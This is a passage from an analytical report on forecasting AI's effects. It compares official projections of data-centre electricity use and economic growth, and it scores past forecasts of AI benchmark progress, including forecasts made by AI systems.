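METR's assessment covered progress inside one company. A scenario of AI's wider effects also needs figures for electricity demand and economic growth, which modellers usually take from public bodies. Utilities and finance ministries plan with the same figures, so a scenario that contradicts them can look reckless. But most official projections include no sudden changes, and some account for AI with a single small number.

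### From chip shipments to electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, builds its data-centre projections from the equipment up. In the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, the key input is the computer industry's own near-term projections of server shipments, with allowance for limits on supply. The servers that matter most contain accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. In simplified form, the rest of the calculation is

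electricity per year = rated power of installed servers × utilisation × overhead × 8,760 hours.

Utilisation is the average power the servers draw, as a share of their rated power. Overhead accounts for everything else in the building, mainly cooling. Cooling takes about 7% of the electricity in an efficient large data centre and over 30% in an inefficient one.

Suppose a company installs 1 gigawatt (GW) of servers that draw 60% of their rated power on average, and overhead adds 30% to that. Together, the servers and overhead would use 1 × 0.6 × 1.3 × 8,760 = 6,833 gigawatt-hours, or 6.8 terawatt-hours (TWh), a year. If the servers drew 80% of their rated power, the total would be 9.1 TWh. A modeller who multiplies a data centre's grid connection by the hours in a year will usually overestimate its electricity use, because operators fill the buildings gradually and often ask for larger connections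 than they need at first.

Counting servers also avoids the harder calculation of projecting electricity demand from individual AI tasks. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years, while newer uses such as video generation and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text. A projection based on tasks therefore has to multiply a rapidly falling number by a rapidly rising one. Server shipments are much steadier, but relying on them ties the projection to the chip industry's expectations.

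The IEA handles the remaining uncertainty with alternative cases. Its 2025 report gives these figures for 2035, except that the Base Case figure is inferred from the others:

| Case | Main assumption | Data-centre use in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption and fewer bottlenecks | over 1,700 TWh |
| Base | Central projection | about 1,200 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI, less energy to meet it | about 970 TWh |
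| Headwinds | Slower adoption and delayed construction | about 700 TWh |

The IEA doesn't assign probabilities to these cases, so a modeller who enters 700 to 1,700 TWh as an 80% interval is adding their own assumption.

### Actual use and the figures for 2030

The IEA estimates that data centres used 415 TWh in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and 485 TWh in 2025. The agency says this 17% growth is in line with its projections. In its 2025 report, it projected average growth of about 15% a year until 2030.

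This test is weaker than it sounds because nobody meters all the world's data centres, and the IEA acknowledges substantial uncertainty about both current and future consumption. The agency's model uses server shipments for past years too. If it assumes the wrong utilisation or overhead, the projection and the "actual" figure could agree while both being wrong in the same direction.

The IEA's Base Case for data center electricity use in 2030 was 945 TWh in its 2025 report and 950 TWh in its 2026 update. The Stated Policies Scenario in its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, has 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). In 2025, the agency's high case, Lift-Off, had use tripling between 2024 and 2030, to roughly 1,250 TWh. The agency now thinks bottlenecks make such rapid near-term growth less likely,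 and it sees more room for a surprise after 2030.

The steady total makes it easy to miss the IEA's bold assumption that growth in AI's electricity use will slow sharply. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030, which is about 25% a year. If growth stayed at 50%, use would rise 7.6-fold by 2030, to nearly 1,200 TWh, more than the IEA expects from all data centres. The IEA expects a slowdown partly because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which it thinks will last at least through 2027. A modeller who expects 2,000 TWh in 2030 should therefore explain how the industry gets around the shortages.

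The IEA's 2025 projection has so far been slightly too low, if anything. Growth in the first year was a little above the annual average it implied, and the agency has since raised its 2030 figure by about 6%, though part of that may be rounding. One year is very little evidence about a six-year forecast. Developers' plans, however, almost certainly overstate future demand. In January 2026, large users waiting to connect to the Texas grid, mostly data centres, had requested over 230 GW, while the grid's record demand was 85 GW.

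### Older estimates and how they travel

Forecasters have overestimated data centres' electricity use before. Eric Masanet and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2020 that this use rose only about 6% worldwide between 2010 and 2018, although the amount of computing rose by about 550%. Servers had become more efficient, and companies had moved work from small server rooms to large, well-run data centres. Some widely quoted estimates had electricity use doubling over roughly the same decade, because they extrapolated from the demand for computing and underestimated the efficiency gains.

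Forecasts of data-centre electricity use can also be too low. Use grew by 12% a year in the five years to 2024, so a modeller who had extended the flat trend of 2010–2018 would have been as wrong as the people Masanet corrected for overestimating it.

In a 2022 paper in *Joule*, David Mytton and Masaō Ashtine traced the sources behind 258 estimates of data center energy use in 46 publications. Fewer than a third of the sources were peer-reviewed, many estimates relied on private market data, and some sources were no longer online. Readers can therefore easily mistake an old number for a new one. For example, a 2026 report may cite a 2023 article, which cites a 2018 projection based on a count of servers from 2014. The only dependable way to avoid this mistake is to follow the citations back to the original source and use the date of its data.

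The same thing can happen with good recent figures. Anyone who cites 945 TWh today is citing a projection that the IEA has revised twice. The figures of 945, 950 and 1,000 TWh all come from the IEA, so they are not three independent forecasts in agreement.

### AI in official growth forecasts

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for the US Congress, includes a separate addition for AI in its growth forecast. AEI, a Washington think tank, puts that addition at 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth. Fortune (2026) reports CBO's estimate that AI will make output in 2036 1% higher than it would otherwise be. The two figures match if the first is a yearly rate, since 0.1% a year compounds to about 1% over ten years.

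CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that economic growth will average 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. AI's contribution is hard to see in that total, which CBO says reflects several offsetting influences, including faster productivity growth from generative AI and slow growth of the labour supply as the population ages. A modeller who wants a baseline without AI should first subtract the 0.1 points already included for AI. Adding a new AI effect to the published 1.8% would count some of that effect twice.

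The Trump administration expects the economy to grow 3.0% a year, while CBO expects 1.8%. After ten years, the economy would be 12% larger at the administration's rate than at CBO's. Official projections from the same government can therefore provide very different benchmarks. The 1.2-point gap between the two growth rates is twelve times the boost CBO expects from AI.

In Britain, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts trend productivity growth, the rate it thinks the economy can sustain. The OBR's *Forecasting productivity* (2025) bases its central forecast on Britain's history and international comparisons, and also sets out alternative scenarios. Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* reports that the central forecast rises from 0.7% in 2026 to 1.0% in 2030. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reports that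 the OBR thinks AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth within ten years, mostly in the second half of the decade.

The 0.8 points is an upper figure for a later period, not the OBR's forecast. Most of it can't be included in the 1.0% for 2030 unless everything else contributes almost nothing. If the boost grew steadily from zero to 0.8 points over ten years, it would raise the level of productivity by about 4%, with three-quarters of that gain coming in the last five years.

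The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is less useful as a source for an AI assumption if the modeller has only its growth forecast, because different assumptions about AI can lead to the same forecast. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares nine forecasts of US growth for 2025–2029, and eight, including the IMF's, lie between 1.9% and 2.1%. Forecasters can reach 2% by assuming a large boost from AI and a shrinking workforce, or no boost from AI and a growing workforce.

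Outside studies disagree far more than the official totals do. Karger and colleagues review estimates by the economist Daron Acemoglu, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Aghion and Bunel, and two OECD teams. Some concern labour productivity (output per hour or per worker), and others concern total factor productivity (TFP), the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. The last column compounds the yearly rates over ten years, except for the Penn Wharton figure, which is already a level.

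| Estimate | Published figure | Gain after about ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points a year (TFP) | 0.7% |
| CBO | 0.1 points a year | 1% |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% by 2035 (productivity and GDP) | 1.5% |
| OECD team, 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 points a year (TFP) | 2.5% to 6.2% |
| OECD team, 2025 | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year (labour productivity) | 4.1% to 13.8% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5 to 1.3 points a year (TFP) | 5.1% to 13.8% |

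CBO is near the sceptical end. The bottom two rows have similar figures, but Aghion and Bunel's range is for TFP growth and the OECD's is for labour productivity growth. Higher TFP also encourages investment, so if a third of income goes to capital, as economists often assume, a lasting rise in TFP growth eventually raises labour productivity growth by about 1.5 times as much. Converted this way, Aghion and Bunel's range becomes 0.75 to 1.95 percentage points a year, well above the OECD's.

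### Asking economists about fast and slow progress

Karger and colleagues ran their survey for the Forecasting Research Institute from October 2025 to February 2026. They kept answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and the institute paid for the time. The institute had invited 4,866 experts, and about one in forty are in the sample. The economists in the sample were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the answers to correct for this.

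Participants forecast the US economy as they expected it to be, then again under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, in scenarios much like LEAP's. The median forecasts of yearly GDP growth were:

| | Overall forecast, 2045–2049 | Rapid progress, 2025–2029 | Rapid progress, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
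| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The overall growth forecasts for 2025–2029 were all 2.4% or 2.5%. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, so it has little effect on their overall figure. If growth is 3.3% in that scenario, it must average about 2.4% in the others to give 2.5% overall. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50% would lift the overall forecast only to about 2.8%. A modeller who expects much faster growth must therefore disagree with the economists about what very capable AI does to an economy, and not only about when it arrives. Consistent with this, Karger and colleagues found that most of the variance in the experts' long-run forecasts comes from beliefs about AI's economic effects, and less from beliefs about the pace of progress.

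The economists expected modest effects mainly because they thought adoption would be slow, noting that electrification and personal computers took decades to show up in productivity. This is a reasonable objection to the 2025–2029 column, since the scenario describes what AI can do by 2030 and most of those years come earlier. The objection is much weaker for 2045–2049, when businesses would have had at least 15 years to adopt the technology.

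The medians don't show how uncertain people were about the rapid scenario. For 2045–2049, the 90th percentile of the combined growth forecasts is 8.4% for the economists and 10% for the AI experts. The researchers capped growth at 10% when they combined the answers, although some experts had forecast well above that.

The economists' forecasts for labour force participation and productivity don't fully explain why they expect faster growth than official forecasters do. They forecast 2.5% growth for the late 2040s, compared with 1.3% and 1.6% in two official long-run forecasts. They also expect only 58.3% of adults to be in the labour force by 2050, against about 62% in CBO's projection, and that difference lowers yearly growth by roughly a quarter of a point. Their TFP growth is 1.5%, against CBO's 1.1%, which adds about 0.6 points after allowing for extra investment. The net gain is around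 0.35 points, well short of the gap of 0.9 points or more between the growth forecasts. Faster population growth or much heavier investment could account for the rest. The mismatch could also arise because each figure is a separate median, so no single economist need hold all of them.

### Testing a scenario of abrupt change

An official baseline gives one central path. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 90% chance of 1.8% growth and a 10% chance that AI raises growth to 10%. If it publishes the median, the figure will be 1.8%, the same as if it thought 10% growth were impossible. The mean would be 2.6%, still far below 10%. So a Congressional Budget Office forecast of 1.8% doesn't by itself make a scenario with 10% growth implausible. The baseline counts against that scenario only if the modeller presents it as the most likely outcome, and even then the agency's reasons for its forecast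 matter more than the figure.

Agencies also change their long-run assumptions slowly. Thwaites and Christensen (2025), in *Trend setters*, point out that before its November 2025 forecast, the OBR had not significantly changed its judgement on trend productivity for eight years. That stability is useful for planning budgets, but it means the central forecast would be among the last places an abrupt change would appear.

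Official figures are much better at exposing scenarios that contradict themselves. If AI halved employment and doubled GDP within ten years, each remaining worker would have to produce four times as much, which means productivity growth of about 15% a year. A scenario that predicts both changes but assumes productivity growth of 5% a year is inconsistent, whatever one believes about AI.

Electricity sets harder limits on AI scenarios. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports the IEA's forecast that world consumption will grow by roughly 1,100 TWh a year. A scenario in which data centres use ten times as much electricity in 2028 as in 2025 requires nearly 4,400 TWh more in three years, while the forecast adds about 3,300 TWh for all purposes. Even if data centres used all of that growth, they would need another 1,100 TWh from existing users. Governments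 might allow this, or AI might speed up the building of power stations, but the scenario has to include those steps and the time they take.

The same check applies to timeline models that extend a trend in computing. Epoch AI puts the growth of training computation at fivefold a year. If chips do 1.4 times as much work per unit of electricity each year and training runs stay the same length, the power needed for the largest run would grow 3.6-fold a year, or about 580-fold in five years. A run that draws 0.1 GW today would become one that draws 58 GW. Asianet Newsable reports that the 93 purpose-built AI data centres the IEA tracks had a potential capacity of 17 GW in September 2026 and should reach about 50 GW when finished. A model that extends the trend for five years under these assumptions therefore implies that a single training run would need more power than all of these data centres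 combined. The trend could continue for a while if chip efficiency improved faster or developers trained for longer.

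## How accurate forecasts of AI have been

A modeller who borrows a forecast needs to know how accurate past forecasts of AI have been. Since 2021, most forecasts of AI systems' test scores have been too low, while some forecasts of AI's wider effects have been too high and others too low. Almost all the forecasts checked against outcomes since then looked ahead four years or less, but timeline models need numbers for much longer periods.

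### Old predictions of human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI from the 1950s onward. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if someone had given a range. Predictions were commonly fifty years apart. More than a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The predictions gave little support to a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just before they die, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

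Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly concluded that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that they had misread the spreadsheet column they used to separate experts from non-experts. It recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions. In the new sorting, 54% of the predictions by researchers working specifically on general AI were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The data are sparse, but they no longer support the claim that expertise makes no difference.

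By 2012, 15 of the predicted dates had passed without human-level AI. Nobody can tell which predicted dates are too late until such AI exists, so these misses don't show that people generally expect AI too soon.

### Steinhardt's contests

Forecasts of test scores are much easier to check. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. Of the other two, one tests whether AI can recognise actions in videos, and the other tests whether it can classify images altered to fool it.

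In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) reports that the forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected 57% and the result was about 68%. They had given results this high very low probabilities on both benchmarks. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on video and somewhat slower on altered images.

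The 50.3% result came out on the day the question resolved. The best score until then was about 7%, so if the question had resolved a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The size of the miss was therefore partly luck. But the forecasters had given almost no probability to such a jump, which was a mistake regardless of when it happened.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be, which may have made some forecasts too narrow, but this limit can't be the whole explanation. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast 2026 performance on the MATH benchmark with no such limit, and the 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

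The next year's forecasts were more accurate. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he scored his forecasts from July 2022 along with other people's. The MATH result of 69.6% fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result of 86.4% at his 66th, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters again missed MMLU badly. He ranked Metaculus and himself above the AI experts in the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, and those experts above its superforecasters. The ranking covers only two benchmarks, and it favours Metaculus because the XPT had asked about 2024, so he judged its participants partly by how far they were from Metaculus's newer forecast.

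### The XPT's first results

Some XPT questions have since resolved, so there is no need for a substitute. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute scores the 38 of 172 questions with known answers. The participants had given these probabilities to what then happened on four AI benchmarks:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
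|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four outcomes. All four depended on better language models, so they are closer to a single surprise that the experts thought two to four times as likely as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, the ratios between the two columns could be multiplied, and the experts would have given the whole set about 65 times as much probability, but that figure overstates the difference because the outcomes share a cause.

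The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Both expected green technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

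Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. A modeller with a good data series should therefore compare any panel's forecast with a plain extrapolation before preferring the panel's.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

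The newsletter AI Digest asked its readers to forecast how AI would develop in 2025, and 421 people answered. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were a much more bullish group than most surveys reach. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts and the results:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
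|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
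| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good overall, though the one for Cybench was much too low and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high by a smaller amount. The revenue forecast was the worst underestimate. Part of the error came from the survey's starting value, which used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, while the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct total gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents also expected public concern to grow far more than it did.

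An analysis for Open Philanthropy of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes also found errors in both directions. Participants underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Nobody else had thoroughly checked the analysis, but it's still a good reason not to assume that forecasters underestimate AI in general.

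A recent forecast by LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated expert panel, was much too low. In late 2025, LEAP's survey asked for the best score AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

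A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier systems had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. With so few problems, five successes are consistent with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The forecast was still wrong, because the question resolves on the best published score, but the jump in ability may be smaller than it looks.

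In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast METR's highest 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The highest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from the experts, 3.5 hours from the superforecasters and 3 hours from the public. By May 8, METR had already measured a time horizon of 3.1 hours.

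These forecasts are almost exactly what METR's long-run trend would give. Suppose the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon, with a doubling time of 207 days. From April 20 there were 255 days left in the year, so

1.5 × 2^(255/207) = 3.5 hours.

At the faster rate METR found for models since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, the answer is about 11 hours. The panel may have had other reasons for its median forecast, but the forecast reflected little or none of the recent acceleration.

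### Scoring forecasts before they are due

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what these leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. Their accuracy is harder to check than the other groups' because they rarely state a probability or say exactly what would count as a correct prediction.

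Todd acknowledges errors in his own forecasts. As a LEAP panellist in August 2025, he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's readers had forecast the 2025 figure correctly with months less information. Of Todd's five formal forecasts, three were within his range or on course to be, and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. If the ranges were 80% intervals, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss two or more out of five about a quarter of the time.

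His choice of questions matters more. Most of the detailed comparisons come from his own March 2025 article and LEAP answers, and they mostly concern test scores and revenue, which have grown exceptionally fast. He also notes that he, like most forecasters, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. But the article gives this one remark and includes several charts of rapid progress, and that emphasis partly reflects what he happened to forecast.

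Checking forecasts before their deadline also favours finding ones that were too slow. Suppose ten people forecast a score for December, and five will turn out too low and five too high. By October the score has passed three of the low forecasts, so they have certainly missed. None of the high forecasts has failed yet, because there are two months left. Anyone counting misses in October will find three, all too low. Todd acknowledges that his forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high.

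*Hurtling through 2026*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, scored ten predictions for 2026 five months early. The forecast of the 50% time horizon had looked too conservative by early March. The prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal was harder to score, because it seemed clearly wrong at first but more ambiguous on inspection.

Todd's most dramatic example also comes from mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years, so the forecast shouldn't count as resolved yet. Even without that claim, 2054 is hard to defend, because AI has reportedly solved hundreds of lesser open problems.

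Events have mostly moved more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario forecast. Todd cites an AI Futures Project estimate that they have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. If that continued from the scenario's publication in April 2025, AI would pass the human level between about September 2027 and May 2028, compared with mid-2027 in the scenario.

A single percentage for the whole scenario hides large differences between individual predictions. AI 2027 predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The AI Futures Project interprets METR's assessment as showing that AI's contribution to research speed is five months ahead of the scenario. Todd also notes that AI 2027 describes the path its authors thought most likely, which reaches milestones earlier than their median forecasts. Progress can therefore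 be slower than in the scenario and still match those medians.

### AI systems as forecasters

Modellers may soon get most of their outside forecasts from AI, since it answers in minutes for a few dollars. The Forecasting Research Institute tests AI forecasters on ForecastBench, which includes only questions about future events. Some questions come from prediction markets, and software generates others from databases, as Epoch AI explains. Testing on past events is riskier because information from after the forecast date can leak into the system. For example, a model's training data might include the result of an election it is asked to forecast. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn of many forms of such leakage in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*.

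In July 2026 the institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the gap had probably closed. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison relies on human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair. The AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions, and the statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable as the human data age.

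For questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives the AI systems the current market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 entrants tested scored worse than they would have by repeating that price, and that none reliably beat it after allowing for the number tested. This is a serious limitation for modellers, because nobody trades contracts on questions such as the share of AI research that AI will do in 2032, so an AI forecaster would have no price to start from.

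AI systems have also done well in open competition. On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. The best AI had come third in the spring cup. The questions resolve within about four months, and the human entrants, who shared a $5,000 prize, aren't necessarily the world's best. In Telling the Future, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies calls such successes "more like exhibition results". *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis that includes four quarterly contests on Metaculus, found that professionals were still ahead of the bots.

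Scenario models need conditional forecasts, such as GDP growth if AI progress is rapid. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. This is a second-hand account of older systems, and the institute is preparing a better test. Until those results are available, a high rank on ForecastBench is weak evidence that a system can make the conditional forecasts a scenario needs.

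A conditional forecast can also be accurate without showing what the condition would cause. Suppose a modeller asks how likely AI accidents are in 2030 if governments restrict AI in 2029. A good forecaster may give a high probability, not because restrictions cause accidents, but because a series of accidents in 2028 would be the most likely reason for the restrictions. To test whether AI can distinguish causation from correlation, the institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

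Real scenarios cannot be rerun, and most conditional forecasts never resolve because their conditions are not met. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance. If that is right, there is about an 86% chance that nobody will be able to score their forecasts for the rapid scenario.

### From two years to twenty

Good short-range forecasters don't agree about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy with their estimates of existential risk and found correlations close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 were about as accurate on 2025 as people with later dates. Forecasters could agree about next year's scores but still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, of Mechanize, who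 has argued that human-level AI is decades away.

One year of results does little to show whether early or late dates are more likely to be right. Suppose people who forecast early dates had given last year's results a 25% chance, and people who forecast late dates had given them 20%. A reader who began by thinking the two equally likely should now give the early dates a probability of 25/(25 + 20), or about 56%. Several years of similar results would help, but only if each year brings new evidence. Scores on related benchmarks tend to rise together, so each additional score may add little.

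Short-range tests can reward a method that is useless in the long run. Predicting that nothing would change did well on the XPT's resolved questions, partly because many of them were about rare events that didn't happen. A forecaster who applied the same rule to a twenty-year question would predict that transformative AI never arrives. Trend extrapolation is more sensible, but a small error in the growth rate compounds. If a time horizon grows fourfold a year and a forecaster assumes 3.4-fold, her forecast will be 15% too low after one year, which few people would notice, and too low by a factor of five after ten years.

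Quick feedback is one of the most important conditions for trusting experts' judgement, according to research that Armstrong and Sotala drew on. Forecasters of benchmark scores and revenue now get feedback every few months, but forecasters of transformative AI get none. A panel's good record over one or two years therefore supports using its growth rates for the next year or two, and perhaps for slightly longer if the trend is steady. It gives little support to a forecast that transformative AI will arrive in the 2040s, which also depends on how much progress transformative AI requires.

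Forecasters' stated ranges can show overconfidence before any outcome is known. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked his readers for 90% intervals on how the best AI would rank in a programming contest by 2027. The intervals were so narrow and so scattered that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be. A modeller can check a panel's ranges in the same way as soon as the panel has answered.

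### Correcting for a known bias

If a panel has been too slow for two years, it's tempting to speed up its next forecast by the same amount. Consider an invented panel that predicts each January how much the time horizon will grow in the coming year. In each of the first two years it forecast a doubling, and the horizon quadrupled. A modeller decides to double the panel's forecasts from then on. The third year could go like this:

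| What happens in year three | Panel's forecast | Corrected forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bias stays the same | ×2 | ×4 | ×4 |
| The panel learns from its mistakes | ×4 | ×8 | ×4 |
| Progress slows down | ×2 | ×4 | ×2 |

In the second and third rows, the panel is exactly right, so the correction causes all of the error. The error also compounds. If the panel has learned and the modeller keeps doubling the panel's forecasts for five years, the predicted horizon will be 2⁵ = 32 times too long.

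Correcting for past errors would have made a later forecast of scores on the MATH benchmark worse. Hypermind's forecasters were 38 percentage points too low for June 2022. Steinhardt's median forecast for June 2023 was at least 69.6%, so adding 38 points would have given an impossible score above 100%. An analyst could avoid this by correcting the odds of a correct answer instead, which Hypermind's forecasters had put too low by a factor of seven. That would have raised Steinhardt's forecast to at least 94%, but the actual score was 69.6%.

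Steinhardt and others had already adjusted for the surprise. One XPT participant cited the first-year results as a warning not to underestimate progress again. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected two mistakes behind his slow forecasts, and his revenue forecast may now be too high. Adjusting these forecasters' later predictions for their earlier errors would probably correct for the same errors twice.

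The direction of the error also depends on what is being forecast. Speeding up all of the AI Digest readers' forecasts would have improved the one for Cybench but worsened the ones for SWE-bench Verified and public concern. Slowing AI 2027's forecasts by a fifth would bring its overall pace closer to the actual one but make its revenue forecast even worse. Correcting a forecast therefore requires a record of how earlier forecasts of the same kind of quantity turned out, preferably forecasts by the same people. Few such records contain more than two or three independent results.

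With so little evidence, a partial correction is usually safer. In the invented case, the modeller could multiply the panel's forecast by √2, or about 1.41, instead of 2. She would then be wrong by a factor of 1.41 in every row of the table, whereas with full correction or none she could be wrong by a factor of two. Better still, she could ask the panel whether it has allowed for its past misses. If it can't answer, she can widen the range on the side where the misses occurred. For LEAP's forecast of the 80% time horizon, that would mean keeping 3.5 hours as a possible value for the end of 2026 and extending the range to at least the 11 hours that the faster trend gives.

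## When several outside forecasts share the same sources

When a modeller doubts one panel's forecast and finds others that agree with it, the agreement is strong evidence only if the forecasters would have made different mistakes. If five forecasters relied on the same faulty measurement, all five are wrong in the same way, and a sixth who used it would seem to confirm their forecasts.

### Counting independent forecasts

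Suppose several forecasts are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The average of n such forecasts is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Five forecasts with r = 0.6 therefore count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5.

The number is so low because part of each error is common to all the forecasters. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) shows that adding experts shrinks only the individual part of the average's error. Suppose five forecasts of when AGI will arrive each have a standard error of 10 years, or a variance of 100. At r = 0.6, 60 of that variance is shared and 40 is individual. Averaging divides only the 40 by five, so the average has a variance of 60 + 8 = 68, or a standard error of 8.2 years.

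A modeller can't detect the shared error from the forecasts alone, because it moves all five dates together. The dates differ only by their individual errors, which have a standard deviation of about 6.3 years. Someone who assumed the errors were independent would calculate the standard error of the average as 6.3/√5 = 2.8 years, about a third of the true figure.

Collecting more forecasts of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, or 1.7 in this case. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) calls such upper bounds "remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) likewise reports that one more correlated expert usually adds very little. Similarly, an analysis published by Metaculus found that its community predictions were almost as reliable with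 ten forecasters as with thirty, though the questions that attracted few people may have differed in difficulty.
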